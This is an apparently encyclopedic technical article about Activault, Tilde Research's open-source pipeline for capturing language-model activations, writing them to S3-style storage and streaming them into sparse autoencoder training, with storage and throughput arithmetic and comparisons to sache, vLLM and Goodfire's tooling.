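# Activault: Tilde Research's open-source pipeline for storing and streaming language model activations

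## What Activault does and why activations are hard to store

Activault is open-source software for collecting, storing and reusing the activations of large language models. Tilde Research, a small interpretability company in San Francisco, released it in 2025. A user gives it a language model, a body of text and a list of points inside the model to record. Activault runs the text through the model, copies the numbers the model computes at those points, and writes them to cloud storage along with the text they came from. It can then stream them to another program, usually one that trains a second, much smaller network for interpreting the language model's computations.

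Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. A billion tokens of text fit on a memory stick, but the activations for that text from a single point in a large model fill about 16 terabytes.

### Activations and hooks

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer id from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each id to a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and 80 layers and a width of 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

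In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the token's incoming vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one point in the network, though some authors use the term for a single number in that list. One run of the model over a piece of text, called a forward pass, produces activations at every point for every token. The software normally discards nearly all of them once it has the prediction. A hook is code attached to a chosen point that copies the activations before they are discarded. Hooks are often attached to the residual stream after a layer, but they can also be attached to the attention and MLP outputs.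 In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) counted four possible training positions in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, or 128 in the whole model, and trained networks on all of them.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with them

Activations are hard to interpret directly. Each number in an activation is the output of one neuron, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than an activation has numbers by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works fairly well as long as only a few features are present at a time.

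A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rebuilds each activation from a handful of features drawn from a long list, and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the activation. The encoder, W_enc with its offset b_enc, turns x into a longer list f, and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature. The decoder, W_dec with its offset b_dec, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises the SAE for using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the K strongest features and has no penalty term. He and colleagues used TopK, with feature lists 8 and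 32 times as long as the activation.

Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a small model that responds mainly to apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as one would expect of an apostrophe detector. Some features are harder to interpret. To score features in bulk, the researchers had a language model describe each one from sample texts and then use that description to predict where the feature would be active in other text. The scores varied a good deal, even among the five features they printed as examples.

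SAEs are one type of what Tilde calls interpreter models, which learn from another model's activations to explain them. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the term in the same sense and describes SAEs as the most successful class so far. A newer type is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented in its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026 and which produces explanations in ordinary prose. Stored activations could therefore be useful for more than SAEs.

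### The arithmetic of storage

The size of a set of activations follows from four quantities:

bytes = tokens × activation width × bytes per number × hooks.

Llama 3.3 70B has a width of 8,192. Each number takes 2 bytes in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that He and colleagues used, so the activations at one hook take 16,384 bytes per token, or about 16.4 TB for a billion tokens. The token ids for the same text take 4 GB as 4-byte integers, so the activations are about 4,000 times larger. He and colleagues assume 2 bytes per id in their own comparison, which would reduce the ids to 2 GB, but 2 bytes can distinguish only 65,536 values and the Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 entries.

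That is one hook. Recording the residual stream after all 80 layers would take 1.3 petabytes.

SAEs are sometimes trained on far more than a billion tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, most of them trained on 8 billion tokens and some on 16 billion. The team stored each number in 4 bytes. Activations from one hook in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB (110 TB), and those from all the hooks in that model and its 2-billion-parameter sibling took up about 17 PiB (19 petabytes). Using 2 bytes per number would have halved the storage, apparently with little loss in quality, since He and colleagues cite *Gemma Scope* as evidence that SAEs do about equally well on 2-byte and 4-byte activations.

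The models under study have also grown. For one experiment in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 7 million activations from a model of width 1,024. At 2 bytes per number, those activations take up about 14 GB, which fits on a laptop. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes adding activation collection to a fast inference server so that the company could apply its methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run.

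Of the four quantities, the width is fixed by the model and the number of hooks depends on the research question, but it may be possible to reduce the number of tokens. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, call activation storage "often a bottleneck" and ask how many distinct activations an SAE needs if it can train on the same ones repeatedly. They fixed the total amount of training, varied the size of the stored set, and measured explained variance, which is roughly the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

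SAEs trained on very small sets of activations were poor however many times the set was repeated, because they could not learn features that never occurred in it. Past a certain size, though, adding new activations helped almost nothing. For an SAE with about 16,000 features and a training budget of 1.28 billion activations from Llama 3.1 8B, 20 million distinct activations were enough, each used 64 times. That cuts storage from 10.5 TB to 164 GB. An SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 million distinct activations, or 1.3 TB.

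This large saving makes the 16.4 TB example look less daunting than it would have a year ago. But the evidence comes from single training runs, most of them on one layer of one model, and the required set grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the 160 million figure applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, which Koriagin and colleagues did not test, the activations from each hook would still take up 2.6 TB.

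Storage also has to be fast as well as large. An SAE is shallow, so each training step is quick and the next batch of activations has to arrive almost at once. He et al. found that loading the data soon became the main bottleneck in training.

### Generating on the fly or storing

There are two basic ways to get activations to an SAE. In on-the-fly generation, the language model runs during SAE training, and the program discards the activations after use. He et al. used this method with a buffer in memory. The language model fills the buffer, and the SAE draws activations from it in random order. Once half of them have been used, the model refills the buffer and the program shuffles it again. Shuffling matters because activations from the same document are similar, and without it the SAE would train on long runs of near-duplicates. The experiments in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse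 Autoencoders* (2026) use much the same method. Text streams through a model with fixed weights, the SAE uses each selected activation once, and new text refreshes the buffer. The full set of activations never exists at one time, so it doesn't need to be stored.

The alternative is to run the language model over the text once, save the activations, and train the SAE later, perhaps on different machines. The saved activations can then be used to train a second SAE with more features or a different sparsity, or for someone else's experiment. Lieberum and colleagues saved their activations on hard drives, in files of 10 to 20 GiB.

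Activault also stores activations, but it puts them in object storage, a type of cloud storage that holds whole files under names and serves them over the network. Amazon's S3 was the original object storage service, and many other providers copy its interface. Activault saves the input tokens in the same files, so a researcher who finds an interesting feature can look up the text that activated it without running the model again.

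### Tilde Research and Sieve

Tilde has between two and ten employees and raised an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, according to *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, a page on the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. Tilde's job advertisement *ML Researcher* gives the company's mission as building "moonshot, applied interpretability solutions". Its interests have since spread to new model architectures and reinforcement learning. In June 2026, the repositories at the top of its GitHub page were modified copies of other groups' tools for these areas.

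Before Activault, Tilde Research had attracted notice for Sieve, a December 2024 project with the researcher Adam Karvonen. The *Sieve* README describes it as a framework for controlling a language model's behaviour through individual SAE features. The test case came from Benchify, a company that used language models to write software tests. Benchify needed those tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, but the models kept using them. When Sieve detects SAE features associated with regular expressions, it uses a hook to shift the model's activations away from them. A hook can change activations as well as copy them.

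The interpretability researcher Sam Marks wrote in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that, if the result held up, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild", meaning one that interpretability researchers had not set for themselves. Marks wanted independent checks, especially on whether a simpler classifier trained on better data would have outperformed the SAE method. Marks estimated a chance of about 30% that the team had just been unlucky with its data. Benchify was not using the method in production at the time.

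Sieve shows roughly how much activation data a small group can work with. Part of the project used ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope, but the team trained its own for Llama 3.1 8B. According to Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* model card, these are TopK SAEs trained on residual-stream activations from layers 8, 10 and 12, using 1 billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so each token takes 8,192 bytes per layer at 2 bytes per number. Storing the whole set would take about 8.2 TB per layer, or 24.6 TB for all three. Tilde does not say on the card whether it stored the activations or generated them on the fly. It gives the computing time as around nine hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is modest for this much data.

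The card also lists two sparsity settings, 64 and 512 active features, and SAEs at both settings can learn from the same activations. Tilde built Activault for this kind of reuse. In the *Activault* README, Tilde names SAE training as the intended goal, claims that the software cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight, and credits an earlier open-source project, sache, as the original inspiration.

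The README is undated, but its sample output comes from Llama 3.3 70B. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) dates that model to December 2024, the same month as Sieve, so the README cannot be older than that. Tilde presents the release as a "community tool" for people with few resources who want to collect activations from the strongest open-weight models, run experiments on them and share the data. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify the code, including commercially. Users pay separately for cloud storage, and Tilde warns in the README that large jobs can be expensive and slow unless users plan them carefully.

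## Collecting activations and writing them to object storage

A collection job needs a storage account, a model and some text. After installing Activault, the user sets an access key, a secret key and an endpoint address as environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the operating system. The endpoint address determines which provider receives the files, so the same commands work with Amazon's S3 and with services that copy its interface. Tilde Research did most of its testing on the cloud provider Nebius and some on Amazon, and warns that other platforms may cause problems. It recommends running the job in the same region or data centre as the storage, which reduces delays and avoids egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's region or network.

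Users set many of the other options in a configuration file. Tilde supplies ready-made files for several large open-weight models, and users can write their own. The file sets the layers and modules to hook, the number of runs sharing the work, and a "data key", a short name that Activault looks up in a separate list to find the dataset.

The user should also decide early how many tokens to collect. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE can be trained on the same activations more than once, so a group that plans to train on a billion tokens may need to collect far fewer.

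### From text to files

Activault loads the model, attaches the hooks and streams the text through in batches, which are groups of token sequences that the model processes at the same time. During each forward pass, the hooks copy the activations, and Activault keeps them with the ids of the tokens that produced them. It then joins several batches into one file, called a megabatch, and uploads it.

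Tilde describes one megabatch from Llama 3.3 70B, collected with a hook on the MLP in layer 24. The activations have the shape [32, 2048, 8192], meaning 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens with 8,192 numbers per token. The residual stream is also 8,192 wide, so the hook evidently copies the MLP's output rather than the values of its more numerous inner neurons. A second array, of shape [32, 2048], holds the token ids.

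The file therefore covers 32 × 2,048 = 65,536 tokens. At 2 bytes per number, the activations take up

65,536 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,073,741,824 bytes,

which is exactly 1 GiB. The token ids add half a megabyte at most. A billion tokens would need about 15,300 files like this for each hook, and recording all 80 layers would need about 1.2 million.

Object storage works best with large files. According to AWS's *Best practices design patterns*, an application can make at least 3,500 writes per second to one prefix, roughly the S3 equivalent of a folder, and small objects typically take 100 to 200 milliseconds each. If Activault saved every token's activation as a separate 16 KB file, 3,500 writes per second would store only 57 MB per second, and a billion tokens would produce a billion files per hook. With 1 GiB files, even a 100-gigabit connection completes only about a dozen writes per second.

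Sache, the project that inspired Activault, uses even larger files. In *Training a Sparse Autoencoder on GPT2 in < 35 minutes*, Lewington-pitsos describes files of about 3 GB, each with just over a million tokens' worth of activations from GPT-2 small, an early language model with a width of 768. Sache writes the activations as raw bytes because they load faster that way, but a program reading them must be given their shape in advance.

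The sequences in Tilde's sample are all 2,048 tokens long, but documents vary in length. Programs that run several documents in one batch often pad the short ones with filler tokens, whose activations are useless for training. A user who has the token ids can filter out these activations later. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting errors in generated code, avoided padding by running one sample at a time, which made extraction slower.

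Activault also keeps a running mean, standard deviation and norm for each hook as it collects activations. The norm of an activation is its length as a vector. A running mean requires only the total so far and the number of values, so a program can update it with each batch without rereading the stored files. SAE training programs often use such statistics to rescale activations, whose typical size varies between layers.

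Uploads happen in the background. Separate processes save the finished megabatches while the main process continues running text through the model. The files end up in a bucket, the top-level container in S3, arranged like this:

```
s3://{bucket}/{run_name}/
  cfg.json
  {hook_name}/
    metadata.json
    statistics.json
    {uuid}--{n}.pt
```

The file cfg.json records the job's settings and information about the model. Each hook has its own directory, so someone training an SAE on one layer can download that layer alone. In each directory, metadata.json gives the shape and number format of the arrays, statistics.json holds the running statistics, and the .pt files hold the megabatches in PyTorch's usual format. Activault saves the token ids again for every hook, which adds very little to the total size.

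### Splitting the work across machines

The command `activault collect` starts the job on a single machine. For larger jobs, Tilde provides scripts for Slurm, which schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, and Ray, which distributes Python programs over several machines. Both scripts take the total number of workers and the range of worker numbers to launch. For example, the arguments "8 0 7" start eight workers numbered 0 to 7. The Slurm script also logs each worker's job ID, and Ray has a dashboard for following progress.

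Large models may need more than the default resources. Tilde's Slurm file requests 16 processor cores, one GPU and 250 GB of RAM per node. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, too much for one 80 GB A100. The sample Ray command requests two GPUs per worker.

`n_runs` is the setting most likely to waste money. Tilde warns that it must equal the total number of runs the user intends to launch, or the job will generate redundant data. Each worker probably uses its own number and `n_runs` to work out its share of the text. If so, launching eight workers with `n_runs` set to 1 would make each one process the whole dataset, and the user would pay for eight copies. Specifying eight workers in the launch command doesn't prevent this, because `n_runs` is set separately in the configuration file.

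The copies would probably not overwrite each other, either, because each file name contains a UUID, a long identifier that is practically certain to be unique. Many workers can therefore write to the same directory safely, but the directory can also end up with duplicate files.

### Checking the output

Activault includes a small command-line tool, the S3 shell, for browsing the results. The user can list files, move between directories, count the files in a directory and its subdirectories, and add up the sizes of the files in the current directory. A billion-token run with files like Tilde's sample should produce about 15,300 megabatches and 16.4 TB per hook. A much lower count suggests that some workers failed, and a count several times too high suggests a wrong `n_runs` value.

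The `inspect` command opens one megabatch and prints the model's name, the array shapes and the range of values, which runs from −6.941 to 4.027 in the sample. It also checks for NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) and infinities, which usually mean that a value became too large for its number format. Either can ruin a training run, because one NaN in the loss can spread to all of the SAE's weights.

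Finally, the shell decodes the token ids into text and shows the start of the first four sequences. In the sample, one starts with a geometry problem and another with a comment about neonatal reviewers. Reading them is a quick way to catch the wrong dataset or garbled text, though the command covers only one file at a time.

### Why Activault uses transformers

Activault runs models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which supports a very wide range of them. Inference engines such as vLLM, which are built to run language models for many users at high speed, are faster. Tilde chose not to use one mainly because uploading was the bottleneck. When the team tried much faster engines, the main process "ran far ahead of the save processes" and the job took about as long as before.

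Tilde adds that Activault only needs prefill, in which the model processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, keeping the GPU busy. It doesn't need to generate text, a process called decode that is slower per token because the model has to produce each token before starting on the next. Tilde says inference engines have less of an advantage over transformers in prefill. Its remaining reasons are compatibility with as many models as possible and the difficulty of getting internal states out of vLLM.

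That last difficulty is now much smaller. In 2026 vLLM's developers added a feature for extracting hidden states, another name for the residual stream after a layer. According to Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, it builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that only stores what it receives. The first version blocked other work while it wrote to disk, but a later page of vLLM's documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists a pool of eight threads for writing in the background.

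vLLM's feature saves one file per request, with the token ids and the hidden states from all the selected layers. It would not replace Activault for every job, because it can't record points such as the MLP output in Tilde's sample. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares it with the project's own tool on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The vLLM feature captured 37 hidden-state tensors per request, while ProjectDMX's tool captured about 438 tensors per forward pass and about 13 times as much data per token. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that lets users record attention queries and keys as well as hidden states. It recommends keeping the number of hooks to a minimum, because capturing too much can slow the engine.

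The best available comparison for estimating how much speed Activault gives up by using transformers comes from *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in released by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026. In its developers' test, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 prompts while the software recorded one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. The gap should be smaller for Activault's prefill-only jobs, because the test included the decode phase, where inference engines have their biggest advantage.

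The same figures imply that plain transformers was more than five times as fast as TransformerLens. Tilde says it avoided TransformerLens and nnsight, a similar library, because it wanted fewer dependencies, fewer things that could fail, and support for more models. It doesn't mention speed as a reason.

The two kinds of software also don't produce exactly the same numbers. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* found small but significant differences between the token probabilities from vLLM and transformers. Schmitt-Ulms lists such mismatches as a source of bugs when people train draft models on hidden states from transformers and then run them in vLLM. An SAE trained on Activault's output and used with a model running in vLLM would face the same mismatch. It is unclear whether that would noticeably affect the SAE's features.

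### When upload is the bottleneck

Tilde doesn't give the speeds, model or number of hooks behind its finding that faster engines made no difference. The finding can't hold for every job, because uploading limits a job only when

tokens per second × hooks × width × bytes per number > upload speed.

AWS re:Post's *Maximizing Amazon S3 transfer throughput to Amazon EC2 instances* gives network speeds for Amazon's rented machines ranging from under 5 gigabits per second to 200 or more, with a limit of 5 gigabits (625 MB) per second on each connection to S3. For Llama 3.3 70B, one connection could carry the activations of about 38,000 tokens per second from one hook, or about 4,800 from eight hooks. Opening several connections at once increases the total transfer speed, up to the machine's own network speed.

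In *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, the developer of sache found that uploading activations from a small model, GPT-2 small, to S3 was faster than generating them, which is the opposite of what Tilde found.

A very large model can also reverse the result. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described an overnight run on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. The company recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes finished in six hours.

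Dividing 33 TB by 3 billion tokens gives 11,000 bytes per token, so 14,000 tokens per second produce about 154 MB (1.2 gigabits) per second, a quarter of what one S3 connection can carry. Goodfire wrote its activations to disk, so the run didn't test uploading, but at this rate the forward pass would probably have been the limit. A faster engine was worth having, since Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

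Adding hooks increases the amount of data to upload. If every extra layer produced the same amount of data and the model ran no slower, four layers would nearly fill one 5-gigabit connection, and about 80 would fill a 100-gigabit link, the highest rate AWS mentions for a single machine. Tilde's reasoning therefore fits jobs that record many points at once or run on machines with modest network connections. For one or two layers of a very large model, Activault's use of transformers could slow collection noticeably.

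### How Goodfire gets activations off the GPU

Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an inference engine similar to vLLM. They split collecting and saving activations into stages that run at their own speeds, because copying a large array from the GPU to CPU memory inside a hook can stop the forward pass until the copy is complete.

During the forward pass, the software copies the activations to a staging buffer reserved in advance in the GPU's memory. This is fast because the data never leaves the GPU. The software also adds a short record to a queue, containing the copy's location, which tokens it came from, and a signal that will show when the copy is complete. Inference then continues.

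A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the activations to pinned memory, a part of the computer's ordinary memory that the operating system keeps in place so the GPU can transfer data there directly and in the background. Another thread compresses the activations and writes them to disk in groups, which evens out differences in speed between the model and the disk.

Kimi K2 Thinking is split across eight GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer, so a hook in the wrong place would capture only a partial result. Goodfire's engineers therefore copy the residual stream just after the model adds the MLP's output, when the GPUs have already combined their results. They also gave up CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that an engine can replay with little overhead. CUDA graphs mainly speed up decode, and Goodfire needed only prefill. Ko and colleagues kept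 CUDA graphs in vLLM Hook by building the capture step into the recorded sequence.

The writing thread also works out which activation belongs to which token. To keep the GPUs busy, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long row and cuts long texts into chunks that it processes separately. Goodfire's software has to split each row back into texts and label every piece with its source and position, so that later programs can put the chunks in order. Activault's megabatches don't need this step because they keep the original grid of sequences and positions, and each token's id is at the same place in the second array as its activation is in the first.

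## Streaming stored activations into training

A collection job writes each activation once, as fast as a large language model can produce it. Training reads the activations again for each new SAE, and an SAE can usually process them much faster than the language model produces them. In *Gemma Scope*, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could train an SAE with 131,000 features on a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. Each activation from Gemma 2 9B took up 14,336 bytes at 4 bytes per number, so the chips needed about 1.3 GB of new data per second. If the storage can't deliver data that fast, the chips wait and training is I/O-bound.

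How much data an SAE needs depends mainly on how many features it has. The encoder and decoder are both matrices with width × features entries. A training step multiplies by each of them, and calculating the gradients takes about twice as much work again, so

operations per activation ≈ 12 × width × features.

The size of an activation is also proportional to the width, so the width cancels out. At 2 bytes per number, the SAE does about 6 × features operations per byte. Doubling the number of features therefore halves the download speed needed to keep the same GPU busy.

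Timings from Goodfire fit this well. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B activations using one H100, a fast data-centre GPU, and reduced-precision arithmetic. A step of 4,096 activations took 0.127 seconds with 262,144 features, 0.255 seconds with twice as many and 0.384 seconds with three times as many. At 2 bytes per number, the smallest of these SAEs would use about 149 MB of activations per second. One with a million features would use about 24 MB per second, partly because it needed a slower method to fit in memory. If step time stays proportional to the number of features, an SAE with 32,768 features would need about 1.2 GB per second, so mainly the smaller SAEs risk being I/O-bound.

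### How sache reached 1,000 MB per second

Sache had this problem in 2024. Its developer ran 678 million tokens of web text through GPT-2 small and saved the activations from the tenth layer to a public S3 bucket. At 4 bytes per number, they took up about 2.1 TB. They were easy to upload but hard to read back quickly.

Early tests suggested that the planned SAE, with 24,576 features, could use at most 800 MB per second on a modest 16 GB GPU. But neither of the standard tools, Amazon's boto3 Python library and the AWS command-line tool, could sustain more than about 250 MB per second.

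The developer instead sent requests directly to S3's web interface. Requesting pieces of a file one after another was too slow, so the program made many requests at once and spread them over several processor cores. Unencrypted connections increased speed by about 40%. Downloads exceeded 1,000 MB per second when the machine was in the same Amazon region as the bucket.

Python programs normally use several cores by running separate processes, which don't share memory, but all the activations had to reach the one process training the SAE. Sache therefore reserves a large block of memory that every process can access. The downloading processes write activations into it, and the training process reads them.

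After these changes, the GPU was the bottleneck. Training an ordinary TopK SAE of the planned size used only about 50 MB of activations per second, which even boto3 could have supplied. The developer then tried a Switch SAE, which divides the features into groups and uses only one group for each activation. This raised the rate to about 550 MB per second, but over 30% of the features never activated until the developer added a loss term to spread the activations across the groups.

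The final run trained on 300 million activations in 26 minutes, not counting the time to generate them. In the sache README, Lewington-pitsos gives a slower time, about 35 minutes, at "420 mbps". This must mean megabytes per second, because 300 million of these activations total 922 GB, which would take almost five hours to stream at 420 megabits per second.

### How RCache works

RCache, Activault's reader, downloads data before the training program needs it. According to Tilde Research, RCache keeps a small buffer in memory, two files by default. When a job starts, the program waits while RCache loads the first data, which Tilde says takes less than 30 seconds. RCache then supplies a megabatch and downloads the next ones in the background while the SAE trains. If the downloads keep up, training doesn't have to pause for more data.

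A simple training loop, adapted from Tilde's example, looks like this:

```python
cache = S3RCache.from_credentials(
    aws_access_key_id=key,
    aws_secret_access_key=secret,
    s3_prefix="my_run/my_hook",  # one hook from one run
    device="cuda",               # or "cpu"
    return_ids=True,             # include the input tokens
)

for batch in cache:
    x = batch["states"]          # sequences × positions × width
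    ids = batch["input_ids"]     # sequences × positions
    x = x.flatten(0, 1)          # one row per token
    for part in x.split(4096):
        train_step(part)         # the user's own SAE code

cache.finalize()                 # clean up
```

RCache returns the activations as "states", still arranged by sequence and position. The SAE treats each token separately, so the `flatten` line turns the array into a list of activations. For a file like Tilde's Llama 3.3 70B sample, that gives 65,536 rows of 8,192 numbers, enough for 16 training steps. Users need the ids only to filter tokens or look up text, and can otherwise leave them out.

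### When downloads keep up

Tilde claims that RCache is fast enough that training is always limited by computation and never by I/O. No reader can guarantee that on every machine, because it requires

download speed > tokens per second × bytes per token.

Tilde gives no download speeds in the README, so the table uses sache's speeds of 250 MB per second with standard tools and 1,000 MB per second with parallel requests. It shows how many tokens per second an SAE could train on at each speed.

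| Model | Bytes per token | At 250 MB/s | At 1,000 MB/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small, 4 bytes per number | 3,072 | 81,000 | 325,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 bytes per number | 8,192 | 31,000 | 122,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 2 bytes per number | 16,384 | 15,000 | 61,000 |

The low numbers for Llama 3.3 70B matter less than they seem to, because training an SAE on a wider model also takes more computation per token. If chanind-goodfire's timings scale as the formula predicts, one H100 training an SAE with about 39,000 features would process 1,000 MB of activations per second, whatever the model's width. With fewer features or more GPUs sharing the work, the GPUs would have to wait for data.

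The 30-second initial wait is a poor indicator of whether downloads will keep up with training. Two 1 GiB files can arrive in 30 seconds at only 72 MB per second, which supplies about 4,400 tokens per second from Llama 3.3 70B. At 61,000 tokens per second, the SAE uses up a whole file in just over a second, so a buffer doesn't help for long if downloads are consistently too slow. The simplest test is to time the loop with the training step removed, then time the training step on data already in memory.

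Even at sache's speed of 1,000 MB per second, reading Goodfire's 33 TB of Kimi K2 Thinking activations once would take more than nine hours, longer than the six-hour run that collected them.

Using each download to train several SAEs can reduce the load. The *Gemma Scope* team ran servers that read activations from disk and passed the same batches to several training jobs, such as SAEs with different sparsity settings. A job that fell behind could get the batches it had missed when the server went through the data again. An Activault user could more simply train several SAEs inside one RCache loop, if they all fit on the GPU. They could also keep a small set of activations in memory and train on it repeatedly, as Koriagin and colleagues did.

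Like downloading, moving data from the computer's memory to the chips can delay training. *Gemma Scope* reports that with small SAEs, this transfer could take longer than the training step itself.

### Shuffling

Tilde doesn't mention shuffling in the README, so users should assume they need to do it themselves. Without shuffling, each batch of 4,096 activations in the loop above would come from just two sequences of 2,048 tokens.

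A user can easily shuffle the rows of `x` before splitting them, so that each batch contains about 128 tokens from each of the megabatch's 32 sequences. Other groups have still mixed their activations much more. *Gemma Scope* shuffled about a million at a time. To match that, an Activault user would have to combine 16 of Tilde's sample megabatches, which together take up 17 GB. Each batch would then have about eight tokens from each of 512 sequences.

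It isn't clear how much shuffling is enough. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that shuffling a buffer of a million activations was important for Pythia-2.8B with 2,048-token sequences, the same length as in Tilde's sample. Earlier work on a one-layer model with 128-token sequences had found otherwise. The *Gemma Scope* team guessed that a perfect shuffle would improve results little further but didn't test this.

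Some evidence suggests that poor mixing can be harmless. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports only minor differences when fine-tuning SAEs on unshuffled activations with either 2 or 32 sequences in each batch. But those SAEs were already trained, and the fine-tuning lasted only 25 million tokens. For a new SAE, shuffling about a million activations seems a sensible default, since the only drawback is the extra memory it uses.

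### Scaling and very large activations

Activations can be hundreds of times larger at one layer than at another, which changes the size of the reconstruction error and so the effect of the sparsity penalty λ. *Gemma Scope* divided all the activations from a given point in the model by one constant, C, chosen to make their mean squared norm 1. The same λ then worked better across layers. After training, *Gemma Scope* built C into the SAE's weights so that others could use the SAE on unscaled activations.

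Activault's stored statistics can supply C, but users should check what they contain. Dividing by the mean norm is not quite the same as making the mean squared norm 1. If the file has a mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each of the numbers in an activation, then

C² = Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ²).

If it has only one mean and one standard deviation for all the numbers together, C² is the width times (μ² + σ²).

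A few very large activations can distort this constant. chanind-goodfire found that activations at the start of a sequence had about 55 times the usual norm in Qwen2.5-3B and 14 times in Gemma 2 2B. If one token in each 2,048-token sequence has 55 times the norm of the others, the mean norm rises by only 3%, but the mean squared norm rises to about 2.5 times its usual value. The user would then scale ordinary activations down too far, and the sparsity penalty would have more influence than intended.

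These activations also make SAEs look better than they are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. An SAE that reconstructs that direction can score well even if it reconstructs everything else badly. The paper's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the main direction.

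Dropping the first token of each sequence is sometimes enough to fix this. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. But when Delisle and Tan ran the model without its usual start-of-text token, the share was still 91% after they dropped the first token. In Qwen2.5-7B, dropping the first token made almost no difference. Users can check Activault's saved token ids to see whether each sequence begins with the start token, and use them to remove other special tokens if necessary.

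Tilde doesn't say that Activault leaves any tokens out of its statistics, so anyone who removes tokens should also recalculate the mean and scale. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes calculating a new constant for each layer from the training data before training starts.

Another approach is to scale each activation separately. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving each one a norm equal to the square root of the model's width. This needs no stored statistics and stops large activations from dominating, but it doesn't always help. On Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan tried a similar method that also subtracted the mean of each activation's entries, and the error outside the main direction rose by almost half. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut that error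 by about a third.

An SAE trained without the large activations may also fail badly on them. In one of Delisle and Tan's tests on GPT-2, such an SAE did worse over all tokens than always guessing the average activation. Users who insert an SAE into a running model should probably leave the original activations in place at the positions excluded from training.

### Loading other people's files

Tilde wants users to share activations, which raises a security problem. PyTorch's .pt format is based on pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, and a malicious pickle file can run code on the computer that opens it. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` loading mode accepts only arrays and a few other simple types. It became the default in version 2.6, but a program can still turn it off.

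Tilde doesn't say in the README which mode RCache uses. Before opening a stranger's megabatches, users should check the loading calls in the code and make sure their version of PyTorch is up to date. The S3 shell's `inspect` command needs the same check because it also opens the files. Sache avoids this risk because it stores raw bytes and reads them only as numbers. Someone publishing a large dataset could also convert it to safetensors, a format designed to hold arrays without executable code.

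### Labelling features from the saved tokens

After training an SAE, researchers usually want to know what its features respond to. Automated labelling, or autointerp, starts by finding passages where a feature is active. Delisle and Tan used much the same describe-and-predict method as Cunningham and colleagues, and set aside about 500,000 tokens for writing the descriptions and another 500,000 for testing them.

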